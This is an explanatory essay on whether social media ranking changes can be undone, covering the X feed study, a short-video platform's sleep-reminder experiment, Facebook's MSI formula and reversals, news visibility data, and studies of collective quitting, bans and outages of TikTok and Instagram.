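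Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected the views of four outside experts, who all thought highly of the research. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, argued that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which happened to be conservative content in the United States in 2023, so the political shift could go in a different direction elsewhere. Belén Laspra, a philosopher, repeated the concern about unmeasured traits. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist, pointed out that X's algorithm changes constantly and that nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

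Her last point matters most for reversibility. Participants took the second survey while still on their assigned feeds, and nobody contacted them afterwards. In the experiment, seven weeks without the algorithm did not change the opinions of people who already used it, but a year might have.

### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a change that a company made and then withdrew. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, had asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it promoted these clips to a randomly chosen 10 per cent of its users by adding a bonus to their ranking score:

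score = usual score + b

The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the user had received one reminder. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the company changed at most one of them. The bonus raised the proportion of users who received a reminder from 2.3 to 18.5 per cent.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the group with the boost with 100,000 from the rest. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the boosted group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. The company then removed the bonus, so the same ranking formula applied to everybody again, but the difference did not disappear. A week-by-week analysis, which gives slightly different figures for the campaign itself, found:

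| | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear difference |

The late-night effect is statistically strong in every week. The effect on total use is weaker, and in three of the six weeks after the campaign it would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

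### How one video could change a feed

Luo and colleagues think the campaign accidentally corrected the recommender's estimates of what people like. If a system underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows them celebrity videos and so collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. The reminder provided some. In their model, the new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and what the latest responses indicate:

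new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × what the responses indicate

The weight w is larger when the responses are more informative. In the model, changing the recommendations has a cost, so the company changes them only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold.

As an invented example, suppose that celebrity videos make up 2 per cent of a user's feed, that she would like 10 per cent, and that the threshold is 1 percentage point. Her ordinary viewing contains almost no evidence of this preference, so w is 0.05 and the estimate rises only to 2.4 per cent, which is too little to change her feed. After she watches the reminder to the end, w might be 0.5. The estimate then rises to 6 per cent, and the system starts showing her more celebrity videos. Ending the campaign does not lower the estimate, because her response is still in the log.

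The researchers also considered whether changes in users alone could explain the effect. The mix of recommended videos shifted across many of the platform's 38 categories. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games videos rose by 3.9 per cent and anime by 2.5 per cent, while books fell by 2.4 per cent. If the clips had persuaded people that late-night viewing was fun, or had merely been a novelty, the effect should have faded quickly and been mostly limited to similar videos. Luo and colleagues add that habit alone would have kept the mix as it was.

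Advertising was harder to rule out, because a celebrity clip might make people want more celebrity content. To test this, they split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

Recommendations increased most in the categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch. The share of recommendations that people played rose in almost every category, and not clearly more in celebrity-related ones. If the clips had worked as advertising, the rise should have been larger there, so Luo and colleagues concluded that the system had learned to choose better videos. They could not fully rule out that the clips made people like the app more in general, but viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed does not control, did not increase.

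The changes in the feed look too small to explain the extra viewing. Celebrity videos made up 2.03 per cent of recommendations, and the boost raised this share by a relative 1.46 per cent during the campaign. At 400 videos a day, that is one extra celebrity video about every eight days. Even if all the extra videos went to the 16 per cent of users who received a reminder because of the boost, each of them would have got less than one more a day. Games increased more, by about four videos a day by the same calculation.

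Cause and effect may also run partly the other way, since people who stay up later for any reason may see more of the games and anime that are popular at night. The published tests do not separate this explanation from learning by the recommender. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the share of celebrity content would rise most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. It did, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

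The most important finding here is that the two groups still behaved differently eight weeks after the company restored its old ranking rule. Whatever the explanation, some effect of the change had lasted, whether in the log, in people's habits or in both.

### Where residual effects remain

Residual effects can remain in three places: users' choices, the training log and the supply of content.

| Where | What remains | What the two experiments measured | What a reset would have to clear |
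|---|---|---|---|
| Users' choices | Followed accounts, habits, opinions | Accounts and opinions on X, viewing time on the video app | Follows that began with a recommendation, and habits and opinions, which a company cannot delete |
| Training log | Responses to what the old system showed | Indirectly, through later recommendations on the video app | Those responses and every model trained on them |
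| Supply of content | Videos made for the old ranking, popularity counts, creators' audiences | Nothing | Counts and audiences built under the old ranking, and creators' reasons for making such content |

A company could undo follows if it had recorded how each one began. For the user who found 20 new accounts, it would remove those 20 and leave the original 80. She might well object, since some of the 20 may be the best accounts she has found on the service. A residual effect is not always harmful, and the company cannot tell from the log which accounts she would be glad to lose. It could ask her, but those accounts may have influenced the opinions she would use to choose.

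Clearing the log takes more than deleting the user's response to the reminder. Over eight weeks, a user of the video app receives about 22,400 further recommendations. That response may have influenced any of them, and the log also contains the user's responses to them. The safest course would be to discard everything recorded since the campaign began and retrain on older data, but the system would then have the same gaps as an old saved model.

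Resetting only the affected users might not be enough either. Luo and colleagues point out that one user's responses also train parts of the model that serve everybody, and that a video popular with the boosted group may rise in other people's feeds. They expect this spillover was small, because the campaign reached few users and changed little of what those users saw. If a company made a change for every user, it would have no unaffected group whose data it could use instead.

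The company could also wait. The late-night effect roughly halved between the first and eighth weeks after the campaign, and at that rate it would take about three more months to fall below 1 per cent. But the campaign lasted only one week. A ranking system that has run for years has had far more time to shape what people follow and what the log contains, so its effects could fade much more slowly.

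Neither experiment could measure changes in the supply of content. Gauthier and colleagues altered too few feeds for creators on X to notice, and the sleep campaign lasted only a week. If X switched everyone to a chronological feed, creators who had learned to write for the ranked feed might adapt within days or take months.

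## Company documents and case reports: attempts to undo ranking changes

Facebook kept parts of one ranking formula for years after its own staff had reported that those parts did harm, although engineers could have changed the numbers in minutes. Internal memos and court testimony, unlike experiments on users, can partly explain the delay because they record what staff proposed and how managers answered.

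Frances Haugen, who leaked the account of Facebook's 2018 ranking test, was also the source of most of the memos. She chose what to copy, and journalists chose what to quote. Lawyers suing Meta have since shown juries more documents, chosen to help their case. Such records are good evidence that somebody made a proposal or gave a particular reason for refusing it, but weak evidence of how often Facebook approved a fix without argument, because routine approvals are rarely leaked.

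### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. In public he presented this as giving up some of the time users spent on Facebook for the sake of their well-being. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, Facebook's analysts never fully worked out why, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

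Facebook measured progress with a points system called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a baby photo with 200 likes and 5 substantial comments would earn 350 points, and a provocative article with 20 likes, 40 angry reactions and 30 substantial comments would earn 1,120.

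In tests that August, the change had roughly the effect Facebook wanted. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn that the formula rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list mocking white people, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. If Facebook had counted every comment as substantial, the comments would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes. Peretti had a commercial interest, but Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint and wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

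Political parties complained too. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new formula had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from half to 80 per cent. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks, but parties in Spain, Taiwan and India described similar pressure.

Facebook employees had said that the ranking formula encouraged angrier posts on Facebook. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That may well be right, but it does not address the employees' narrower claim.

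### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Staff concentrated on a part of the formula called downstream MSI. When choosing posts for a user, the software also predicted how people further down the chain would respond if the user shared a post and their friends reshared it. A likely argument among strangers could therefore put a post in a user's feed even if it did not interest that user.

Facebook removed this boost from posts about civic and health topics after early tests reduced the spread of false content. Hagey and Horwitz date the change to spring 2020. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president for integrity (the work of limiting harmful content), says in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) that the company began phasing out such models in late 2019.

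Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other topics. According to her April 2020 memo, he was willing to test this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook therefore depended on software to recognise which posts were civic. An undated internal Facebook plan proposed removing the boost from all posts in what it called at-risk countries, because the software missed many civic posts there.

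These were the main proposals and their results:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the downstream boost from civic and health posts | Adopted by spring 2020 | It reduced false content in tests |
| Remove it from posts on all topics | Not approved in April 2020 | Possible loss of MSI |
| Give angry reactions little or no weight | Held back in 2019, adopted in September 2020 | At first, reluctance to treat emotions differently |
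| Strongly demote posts that users would call "bad for the world" | Replaced by a weaker version in 2020 | People opened Facebook less often |
| Demote posts that attract hateful comments | Adopted for groups but not for pages | Disputed |

Even a simple ranking change could take Facebook more than a year. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes in 2017 and as four in 2018. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation. A proposal to cut the angry reaction's weight began to circulate that July, but managers stopped it at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, meaning that the company preferred not to judge one emotion against another. Facebook cut the weight to zero 14 months after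 the proposal began to circulate, once further research had shown that people disliked receiving angry reactions.

Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their level of activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off. They seem to be right about this one signal, but it was a small one. In 2020, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At four points each, the angry reactions would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from those three buttons. Removing the downstream boost from every post might have affected activity much more.

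Some fixes also failed because other parts of the formula counteracted them. Facebook usually demoted a harmful post by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. A post with that score could still top a feed after it was halved, so Facebook also had to change the boosts that raised scores for the demotions to work.

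The last row of the table concerns software that detects what Facebook called "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but provoke hateful replies. Two people told Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*) that policy staff had kept the software off pages because it would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this and said the software could punish a publisher for its followers' comments, or let opponents damage a page by flooding it with abuse. Both reasons concern fairness to publishers rather than engagement, so lost engagement cannot explain every refusal.

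### Targets, experiments and revenue

Facebook judged proposed fixes partly by their effect on MSI, the score that the formula was meant to raise. If removing the downstream boost made users 5 per cent happier with their feeds but reduced comments by 2 per cent, a team with an MSI target would record only a loss. The plan for at-risk countries measured misinformation, but it also listed MSI and sessions (the number of times people open Facebook) as "core growth metrics".

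Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments show how a measure of usage could change a design. Facebook asked users which posts they considered good or bad for the world, and trained a model to predict their answers. Demoting the posts predicted to be bad reduced objectionable material in the feed, but sessions also fell. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable material in the feed than the first version had, but no longer reduced sessions, and managers approved it. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. His statement is compatible with these events, since the effect on usage could have been decisive without being the only consideration.

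Teams also had targets for use. In his deposition for a trial in New Mexico, Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been a major goal, but said that the company had focused on other measures since some point in 2017 (Fortune, 2026). His account fits a 2016 email, an exhibit in a trial in Oakland, which gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent" (The Next Web, *‘The young ones are the best ones’*). It also fits the 2018 change, in which Facebook accepted less time on the site in return for more interaction.

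The Daily Journal reports that jurors in Los Angeles saw Instagram "milestones" in which daily use would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the service valuable, and denied that the milestones reflected an effort to maximise scrolling. If managers did treat them as targets, daily use had to grow by about 4.8 per cent a year, and a safety change that reduced it by 1 per cent would offset about a fifth of that year's growth. The milestones do not prove that anyone rejected a change for this reason.

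Ranking changes affect revenue less directly, because advertising income does not always follow use, and did not in the 2018 ranking test. Advertising on Facebook and Instagram brought in nearly all of Meta's $86 billion in revenue in 2020. If a ranking change reduced use by 1 per cent and advertising income fell in proportion, the company would lose about $860 million a year. A Meta executive told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that Instagram does not optimise for time spent because doing so would make its advertising less lucrative, according to MLex (2026). The executive was testifying in Meta's defence, but the reasoning is plausible because advertisers pay more readily for purchases and clicks than for idle scrolling.

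Users' friend lists can come to depend on ranking too. According to a leaked note quoted by Gizmodo, better ranking lowers "the cost of 'bad' friendships". A user can accept a request from a dull acquaintance because the software will seldom show that person's posts. If Facebook then brought back the chronological feed, the user would see all of them. According to the same note, use drops immediately wherever Facebook disables ranking. Friend lists that users built under a ranked feed may be part of the reason.

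### Reversals that went through

Facebook and Instagram have undone several large changes in public:

| What the company undid | Who approved or announced it | How quickly | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate feed for pages | Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed | After more than four months of testing | The single feed returned with fewer posts from pages |
| Emergency measures for the 2020 election | Facebook's managers | Within weeks for some measures | Several came back in January 2021, and a few never ended |
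| Instagram's full-screen feed and some of its recommended posts | Mosseri, by then head of Instagram | Within days of celebrity complaints | Recommended content grew again |
| The reduction in political posts | Zuckerberg | Almost four years after the first tests | Meta began recommending political posts again |

These cases are known because the company announced them or employees leaked the details. Engineers reverse many smaller changes without telling the public, and companies have little reason to publicise a failed reversal. The table therefore cannot show how often reversals succeed.

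### The separate Explore feed

In October 2017, Facebook tested splitting the News Feed in two in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. Posts from friends stayed in the main feed, while posts from the pages of publishers, companies and celebrities moved to a second feed called Explore unless the page's owner paid to promote them. Facebook gave users no warning, and few understood what had happened, according to The Next Web's *Facebook pumps the brakes on its secondary News Feed, ‘Explore’* (2018).

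TechRadar reported a calculation by the Slovak journalist Filip Struhárik that his country's 60 biggest media pages received four times fewer likes, comments and shares after the test began. Publishers protested, but Mosseri gave a different reason for ending the test on 1 March 2018. He said that people in surveys were less satisfied with the posts they saw and that the split had not helped them connect with friends (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test*). Facebook did not publish the surveys, so outsiders cannot tell how much the protests mattered.

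When Facebook ended the test, the six countries returned to the same News Feed as the rest of the world. That feed had changed since October, so Slovak publishers did not get their old one back. Two months before the test ended, Facebook had begun to favour friends over pages everywhere, and Mosseri made clear that this would continue.

### The emergency measures of 2020

Facebook designed its emergency election measures so that it could remove them. A few days after the vote on 3 November 2020, staff told Zuckerberg that false claims about the election were spreading quickly. He agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score for each publisher. Roose and colleagues report that mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, while strongly partisan pages on the right and left became less visible.

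Some employees asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Rosen answered that the company had never planned to make the measures permanent. Facebook rolled back as many as 22 of them at some point after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). According to the memo that Jackson helped to write, Facebook ended many of its measures based on the quality score and briefly restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It kept at least two restrictions. One demoted videos from publishers with low scores, and the other stopped Facebook from recommending groups less than 21 days old. It dropped other limits on groups after an internal study found that they prevented too little harm to justify the lost growth.

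Rosen later wrote that Facebook had removed some measures gradually, as warning signs, such as user reports, returned to normal, and had kept many others until the new president's inauguration. He called it "absurd" to blame the attack on the handling of these measures. His account and the leaked memo can both be correct, since the 63 measures ended at different times. In both accounts, Facebook could turn the measures on and off easily.

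Although such changes were easy to make, Facebook did not always make them quickly. According to Fortune (2021), it did not apply its strongest measures on 6 January until the violence had begun, and managers approved several more at emergency meetings later that day. Merrill and Oremus report that one measure restored after the riot capped the weight on live video at 60 times the usual level, when it could previously reach 600 times. Changing the code may have taken only minutes, but someone first had to recognise the danger and accept the drawbacks of acting.

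### Instagram's retreat of 2022

In July 2022, Instagram was testing a full-screen feed on a small share of users and showing people more posts from accounts they did not follow. On a Monday late that month, Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian shared a meme that read "Make Instagram Instagram again". By Thursday the company had agreed to remove the full-screen test over the next week or two and to recommend fewer posts for a while.

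In an interview for Platformer's *Instagram walks back its changes*, Mosseri said he abandoned the full-screen design because users disliked it and the usage figures were poor. People also complained about the growing amount of video, but they were watching and sharing more of it, and he refused to reverse that. This suggests that complaints alone would not have ended the full-screen test. The test was also easy to end, because few users had it and Instagram was still running the ordinary feed for everyone else.

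Mosseri said that the cut in recommendations was temporary and would last until Instagram got better at choosing them. Zuckerberg had announced the same week that recommended posts, then about 15 per cent of what people saw on Facebook and more on Instagram, would reach about 30 per cent by the end of 2023. Meta had just reported its first fall in quarterly revenue and was losing users' attention to TikTok. Mosseri later testified in the US government's antitrust case that better recommendations had helped Instagram grow while the share of time people spent on friends' posts had fallen, according to Feiner (2026). That share also fell because people had moved their own photos to private messages and to stories, which disappear after a day.

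### Political content, 2021 to 2025

Meta took much longer to reduce political content than to bring it back. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the first tests of the reduction on 10 February 2021, in *Political Content in Feeds*. Anna Stepanov had asked Zuckerberg the previous year to weaken the downstream boost. Meta said users wanted fewer political posts. In November 2022 it said such posts made up about 3 per cent of what people saw on Facebook in the United States.

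That August, Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. It applied this change worldwide in July 2022, 17 months after the first tests. In 2023, it also took steps to stop several political posts from appearing in a row. In early 2024, Meta decided to stop actively recommending political posts, according to Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025).

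Zuckerberg announced the reversal on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. He said that people had started asking for political content again and that "it feels like we're in a new era now". Mosseri also said that Instagram had found it impractical to draw a line between political posts and others (The Washington Times, 2025), and that users would see more political content starting that week. Meta published no test results to support the reversal, whereas in 2021 and 2022 it had at least described its surveys.

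Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* (2025) says the company will treat political posts "more like other types of content" and let users adjust how much they see, but Meta did not promise to restore the 2020 formula.

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, measured the effect of Facebook's ranking changes from outside the company. They compared reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations with reactions to 21 pages about topics such as sport, shops and restaurants. Reactions to news fell by 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose. The news organisations kept posting at about the same rate, so a drop in posting does not explain the fall.

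The starting point makes the fall look somewhat larger, because it includes the 2020 election. These were the average reactions per news post:

| Period | Reactions per post |
|---|---|
| March 2018 to April 2020 | 1,551 |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 |
| April to December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 |

Reactions fell to 520, about 66 per cent below their level in the two years before April 2020. By early 2025, they had recovered to about 77 per cent of that earlier level, or half the election-year level.

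It is uncertain how much of the recovery came from Meta's reversal, because the recovery may have begun before the reversal was announced. Talaga and colleagues used software that estimates when a trend changed. Its best estimate was 9 December, a month before the announcement, with a plausible range of 11 November to 12 January. The reversal could therefore be the cause, but so could interest in the incoming government. The data end only five weeks after the announcement. The increase also went to low- and medium-quality outlets and not to the best ones, so the mix of news would have been different even if the total had returned to its old level.

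More reactions on Facebook did not clearly bring publishers more visitors. In *Meta's Content Policy Reversal Makes Almost No Difference for News Pubs*, Donnelly reports figures from the analytics company Chartbeat for 3,769 websites, which showed no clear rise or fall. The Boston Globe and Dow Jones also reported no difference. Donnelly suggests that Meta may have brought back political posts while still demoting posts with links to other sites. If so, Meta left in place the rule that mattered more to publishers.

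### Publishers who depended on the feed

Publishers had built businesses on Facebook's ranking and had no say in changes to it. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the data firm Comscore showing that BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13 per cent in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. ABC News lost 12 per cent, Breitbart 46 per cent and the local news site Topix 53 per cent. Slate said Facebook was sending it less than a fifth as many readers as a year earlier, but that decline had begun in January 2017, so the 2018 change can explain only part of it.

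LittleThings, which published cheerful stories and advice for women, closed at the end of February 2018. Its chief executive said that Facebook's new ranking formula had cut the company's unpaid traffic from Facebook by 75 per cent. The company may have preferred to blame Facebook for its closure, and no outsider appears to have checked its accounts.

*Facebook Friends* (Gruen and Townes, 2018), a study for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, found much milder effects at eight non-profit news organisations. It compared the three months before the January change with the three months after. Visitors from Facebook fell by between 9 and 33 per cent at five of the eight and rose at the other three. The largest rise, 54 per cent, was at an organisation whose subject had suddenly become national news. Two of the publishers that lost about 30 per cent of their Facebook visitors still gained visitors overall,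 by 11 and 13 per cent, because more people came from other sources such as search engines.

Gruen and Townes suggest that readers shared these organisations' articles themselves, which the new formula favoured, while commercial publishers relied on posts from their own pages. Eight organisations are too few to test this idea, and the study had no comparison group.

The loss also depends on how much of a publisher's audience comes through Facebook. If a site gets 10 per cent of its visitors from Facebook and loses three-quarters of them, it loses 7.5 per cent of its audience. A site that gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Facebook would lose 60 per cent, and might close before a rollback could help it. LittleThings closed less than two months after Facebook announced the change. A mobile gaming company later bought what was left and relaunched it, but Facebook could not have brought back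 the original business by restoring the old ranking weights.

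## Bans, outages and withdrawals: what happens when everyone loses a service

A person who deletes TikTok while her friends keep it loses the videos and also misses her friends' conversations about them. If everyone loses TikTok on the same day, she still loses the videos, but her friends have no new ones to discuss without her. Losing TikTok along with everyone else may therefore hurt her less than quitting alone, and she may even welcome it.

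Governments, courts and technical faults have removed services from whole countries at once. These events show what people do when everybody has to leave, but users lose access to friends, messages and stored videos on the service as well as to its recommender.

### What students would pay to leave together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) estimated, in dollars, the difference between quitting an app by yourself and quitting it together with other users. In the summer of 2023 they asked more than 1,000 US college students about giving up an app for four weeks. Their final samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

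Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the app and giving it up for various sums, until the researchers knew the lowest sum the student would accept to within $20. A computer generated the actual offer. If a student's price was $60, an offer of $50 got her nothing and an offer of $80 would pay her the full $80. Pretending that her price was $100 could not raise the offer, and would make her miss an $80 deal that she wanted.

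The users' average prices depended heavily on what everybody else would do:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The researchers have also asked all other participants at the university to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Among TikTok users, 92 per cent wanted to be paid to leave on their own, but 60 per cent would have paid for everyone to leave. On Instagram, the figures were 86 and 46 per cent. People who did not use TikTok were even keener to see it go. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) puts the average payment for everyone to leave TikTok at $43 across users and non-users, which implies about $64 for non-users alone.

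A small table helps to explain these prices. It sets the value of a campus without TikTok at zero and treats the middle situation as if all the other students had really left. The average user's position is then:

| | She stays on TikTok | She leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The others stay | −$24 | −$79 |
| The others leave | +$39 | $0 |

A student is $55 better off staying on the app if the others stay, and $39 better off if they leave. But if they all stay, each ends up at −$24, when each would have had zero if they had all left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bursztyn and colleagues call it a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer not to exist. These students stay partly because adoption has made it worse to be without the app, whereas users in Arthur's model stay with the leading technology because adoption has made it better.

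The researchers also asked users who wished the app didn't exist why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40 per cent of these users on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram.

### Do the prices measure welfare?

The figure of +$39 is odd. Taken literally, it means the average user would enjoy TikTok far more if her fellow students were not on it. Bursztyn and colleagues point to other research in which people valued things more when others could not have them. That may explain part of it, but students may also have found the questions hard to compare, because in the middle situation they were still deciding only for themselves and in the last one for the whole campus.

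To test whether students simply disliked phones or technology companies, the researchers asked another group about map apps. These students still wanted a large payment to accept everyone losing their maps, so the method does not automatically produce negative values. But they wanted less than they did for giving up maps on their own, even though few people can feel left out because others have directions. Something besides fear of missing out may therefore lower the amount students ask for in the collective question. Generosity may be one reason, since the researchers said they would pay the other students whatever those students required, and voting to shut the app down would therefore give classmates money.

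When asked a simpler question, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without it, although 60 per cent would have paid for four weeks without it on campus. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent preferred a world without it and 46 per cent would have paid for the four weeks. Some students may have wanted a month's break during the summer holidays without wanting the service abolished.

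The volunteers were also unusual. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a study that might require them to leave. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent preferred a world without the app. This brings the share among all Instagram users, willing and unwilling, to about 47 per cent, which is still high for a product they use by choice.

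Students gave their prices without knowing whether the large shutdown would happen. The researchers promised to carry it out only at universities where they could recruit two-thirds of the students, but the survey company's panel covered on average 7 per cent of a university's students. Students asked about Instagram put the chance of a shutdown at about 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the app's existence, which suggests that doubt about the shutdown did not cause the negative result.

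In the first version of the study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) reported $59 for leaving TikTok individually and $28 for closing it for everyone. These figures are still cited, for example in Donaldson (2026), *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?*. The peer-reviewed version, which Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) published in the *American Economic Review*, gives slightly different amounts but reaches the same conclusion.

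The experiment is good evidence that many students stay on these apps partly because others do, but weaker evidence that a ban would make the average person better off by a particular sum. Some bans would also fail to bring about the departure that the students put a price on. In May 2026, a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reported that about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 was complying with the country's social media ban. Young people would consider complying worthwhile only if about two-thirds of their age group did so.

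### Where people go when everyone leaves

Banning one recommender does little to reduce how much recommended content people see if they switch to another, which economists call substitution. How much people substitute may also depend on whether one person leaves or everyone does, because creators and friends can move to the rival app as well.

In early January 2025, when a US law threatened to close TikTok within days, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 for *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*. Each participant said how much they would want to be paid to give up one other app (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat) for four weeks if TikTok continued, if they alone had to leave TikTok, and if TikTok was banned for everyone. If someone wants more for giving up Instagram when TikTok is gone than when it continues, Instagram is a substitute for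 TikTok.

For example, 37.7 per cent valued Instagram more when they alone had to leave TikTok, and 23.7 per cent valued it less. The difference is a net share of about 14 percentage points. The net shares for all three apps were:

| App | Leaving TikTok alone, compared with no ban | Ban for everyone, compared with no ban | Ban for everyone, compared with leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 13.9 | 48.1 | 25.0 |
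| YouTube | 24.4 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| Snapchat | Slightly below zero | 14.8 | 15.5 |

Snapchat, which people use mainly to send messages, was a substitute for TikTok only when everybody left TikTok, not when one person did. In a further survey, 601 people expected creators to move to YouTube and friends to move to Snapchat, with Instagram in between.

The researchers' model shows how this feedback works. If TikTok gets slightly worse and nobody considers what others will do, a share *a* of users moves to a rival. For each user who moves, the rival becomes more attractive and TikTok less so, by a combined amount *b*. The total share that moves is then

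a / (1 − ab)

With invented values of 0.10 for *a* and 3 for *b*, 10 per cent leave at first. Their departure prompts another 3 per cent to leave, then 0.9 per cent, and so on until about 14.3 per cent have left. An experiment on scattered users would measure only the first 10 per cent. The formula assumes that everybody uses exactly one app. If two apps are more useful together, the feedback can reverse, and some users of the first may give up the second too.

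Prices can show whether people would value an app more, but not how long they would spend on it. To measure time, a study at the University of Chicago used a challenge in which more than 800 students, almost 11 per cent of its undergraduates, tried to limit TikTok and Instagram to one hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. In earlier studies of people who left alone, only 9 to 41 per cent of the time went to other social apps. The Chicago figure should be treated with more caution than the prices, because the study had no control group that kept its usual habits, and exams or the weather could also have affected the students' phone use. Two of the researchers hold shares in a company that supplied data.

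### Outages and the day TikTok went dark

The best figures on how users shift their time between services come from the US government's antitrust case against Meta. Meta wanted to prove that TikTok and YouTube were its competitors, so its lawyers had an incentive to present evidence of heavy switching. The government presented no measurements of its own to contradict that evidence. It lost the case and filed a notice of appeal in January 2026.

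In an experiment for Meta, the economist John List recorded how 6,000 people used their phones for four weeks. He then paid a random group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, while the others received a fixed sum. The first group cut their time on the app by about two-thirds. To find out where the freed time went, List divided each app's share of it by the app's previous share of phone time. An app that had taken 10 per cent of phone time and received 20 per cent of the freed time would score 2. For people who gave up Facebook time, Instagram scored 4, TikTok 2.7, YouTube 2.1 and Snapchat 1.9. No other app scored much above 1.

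People in this experiment left individually, but outages affected everyone. When YouTube failed for 90 minutes in October 2018, time on Facebook rose by 7 per cent. When Meta's own apps failed for about six hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most time, followed by YouTube. Reels, Instagram's version of TikTok, was still new, so many of the people who switched were probably missing posts from friends, but they watched strangers' videos instead.

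TikTok closed in the United States on 18 January 2025 for roughly 14 hours, and more than 170 million Americans used it. ITIF's *Economic Experiments Weaken FTC's Case Against Meta* (2025), from a think tank that opposed the government's case, describes how Meta's experts analysed the shutdown:

effect = change among US users − change among similar users whose TikTok still worked

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that happened everywhere that weekend. In a simpler comparison with earlier weekends, Americans spent 58 or 72 per cent more time on Instagram, depending on the data, and 10 or 12 per cent more on Facebook. Teenagers doubled their time on Instagram. Facebook still gained more minutes overall than Instagram, because people already spent much more time on it.

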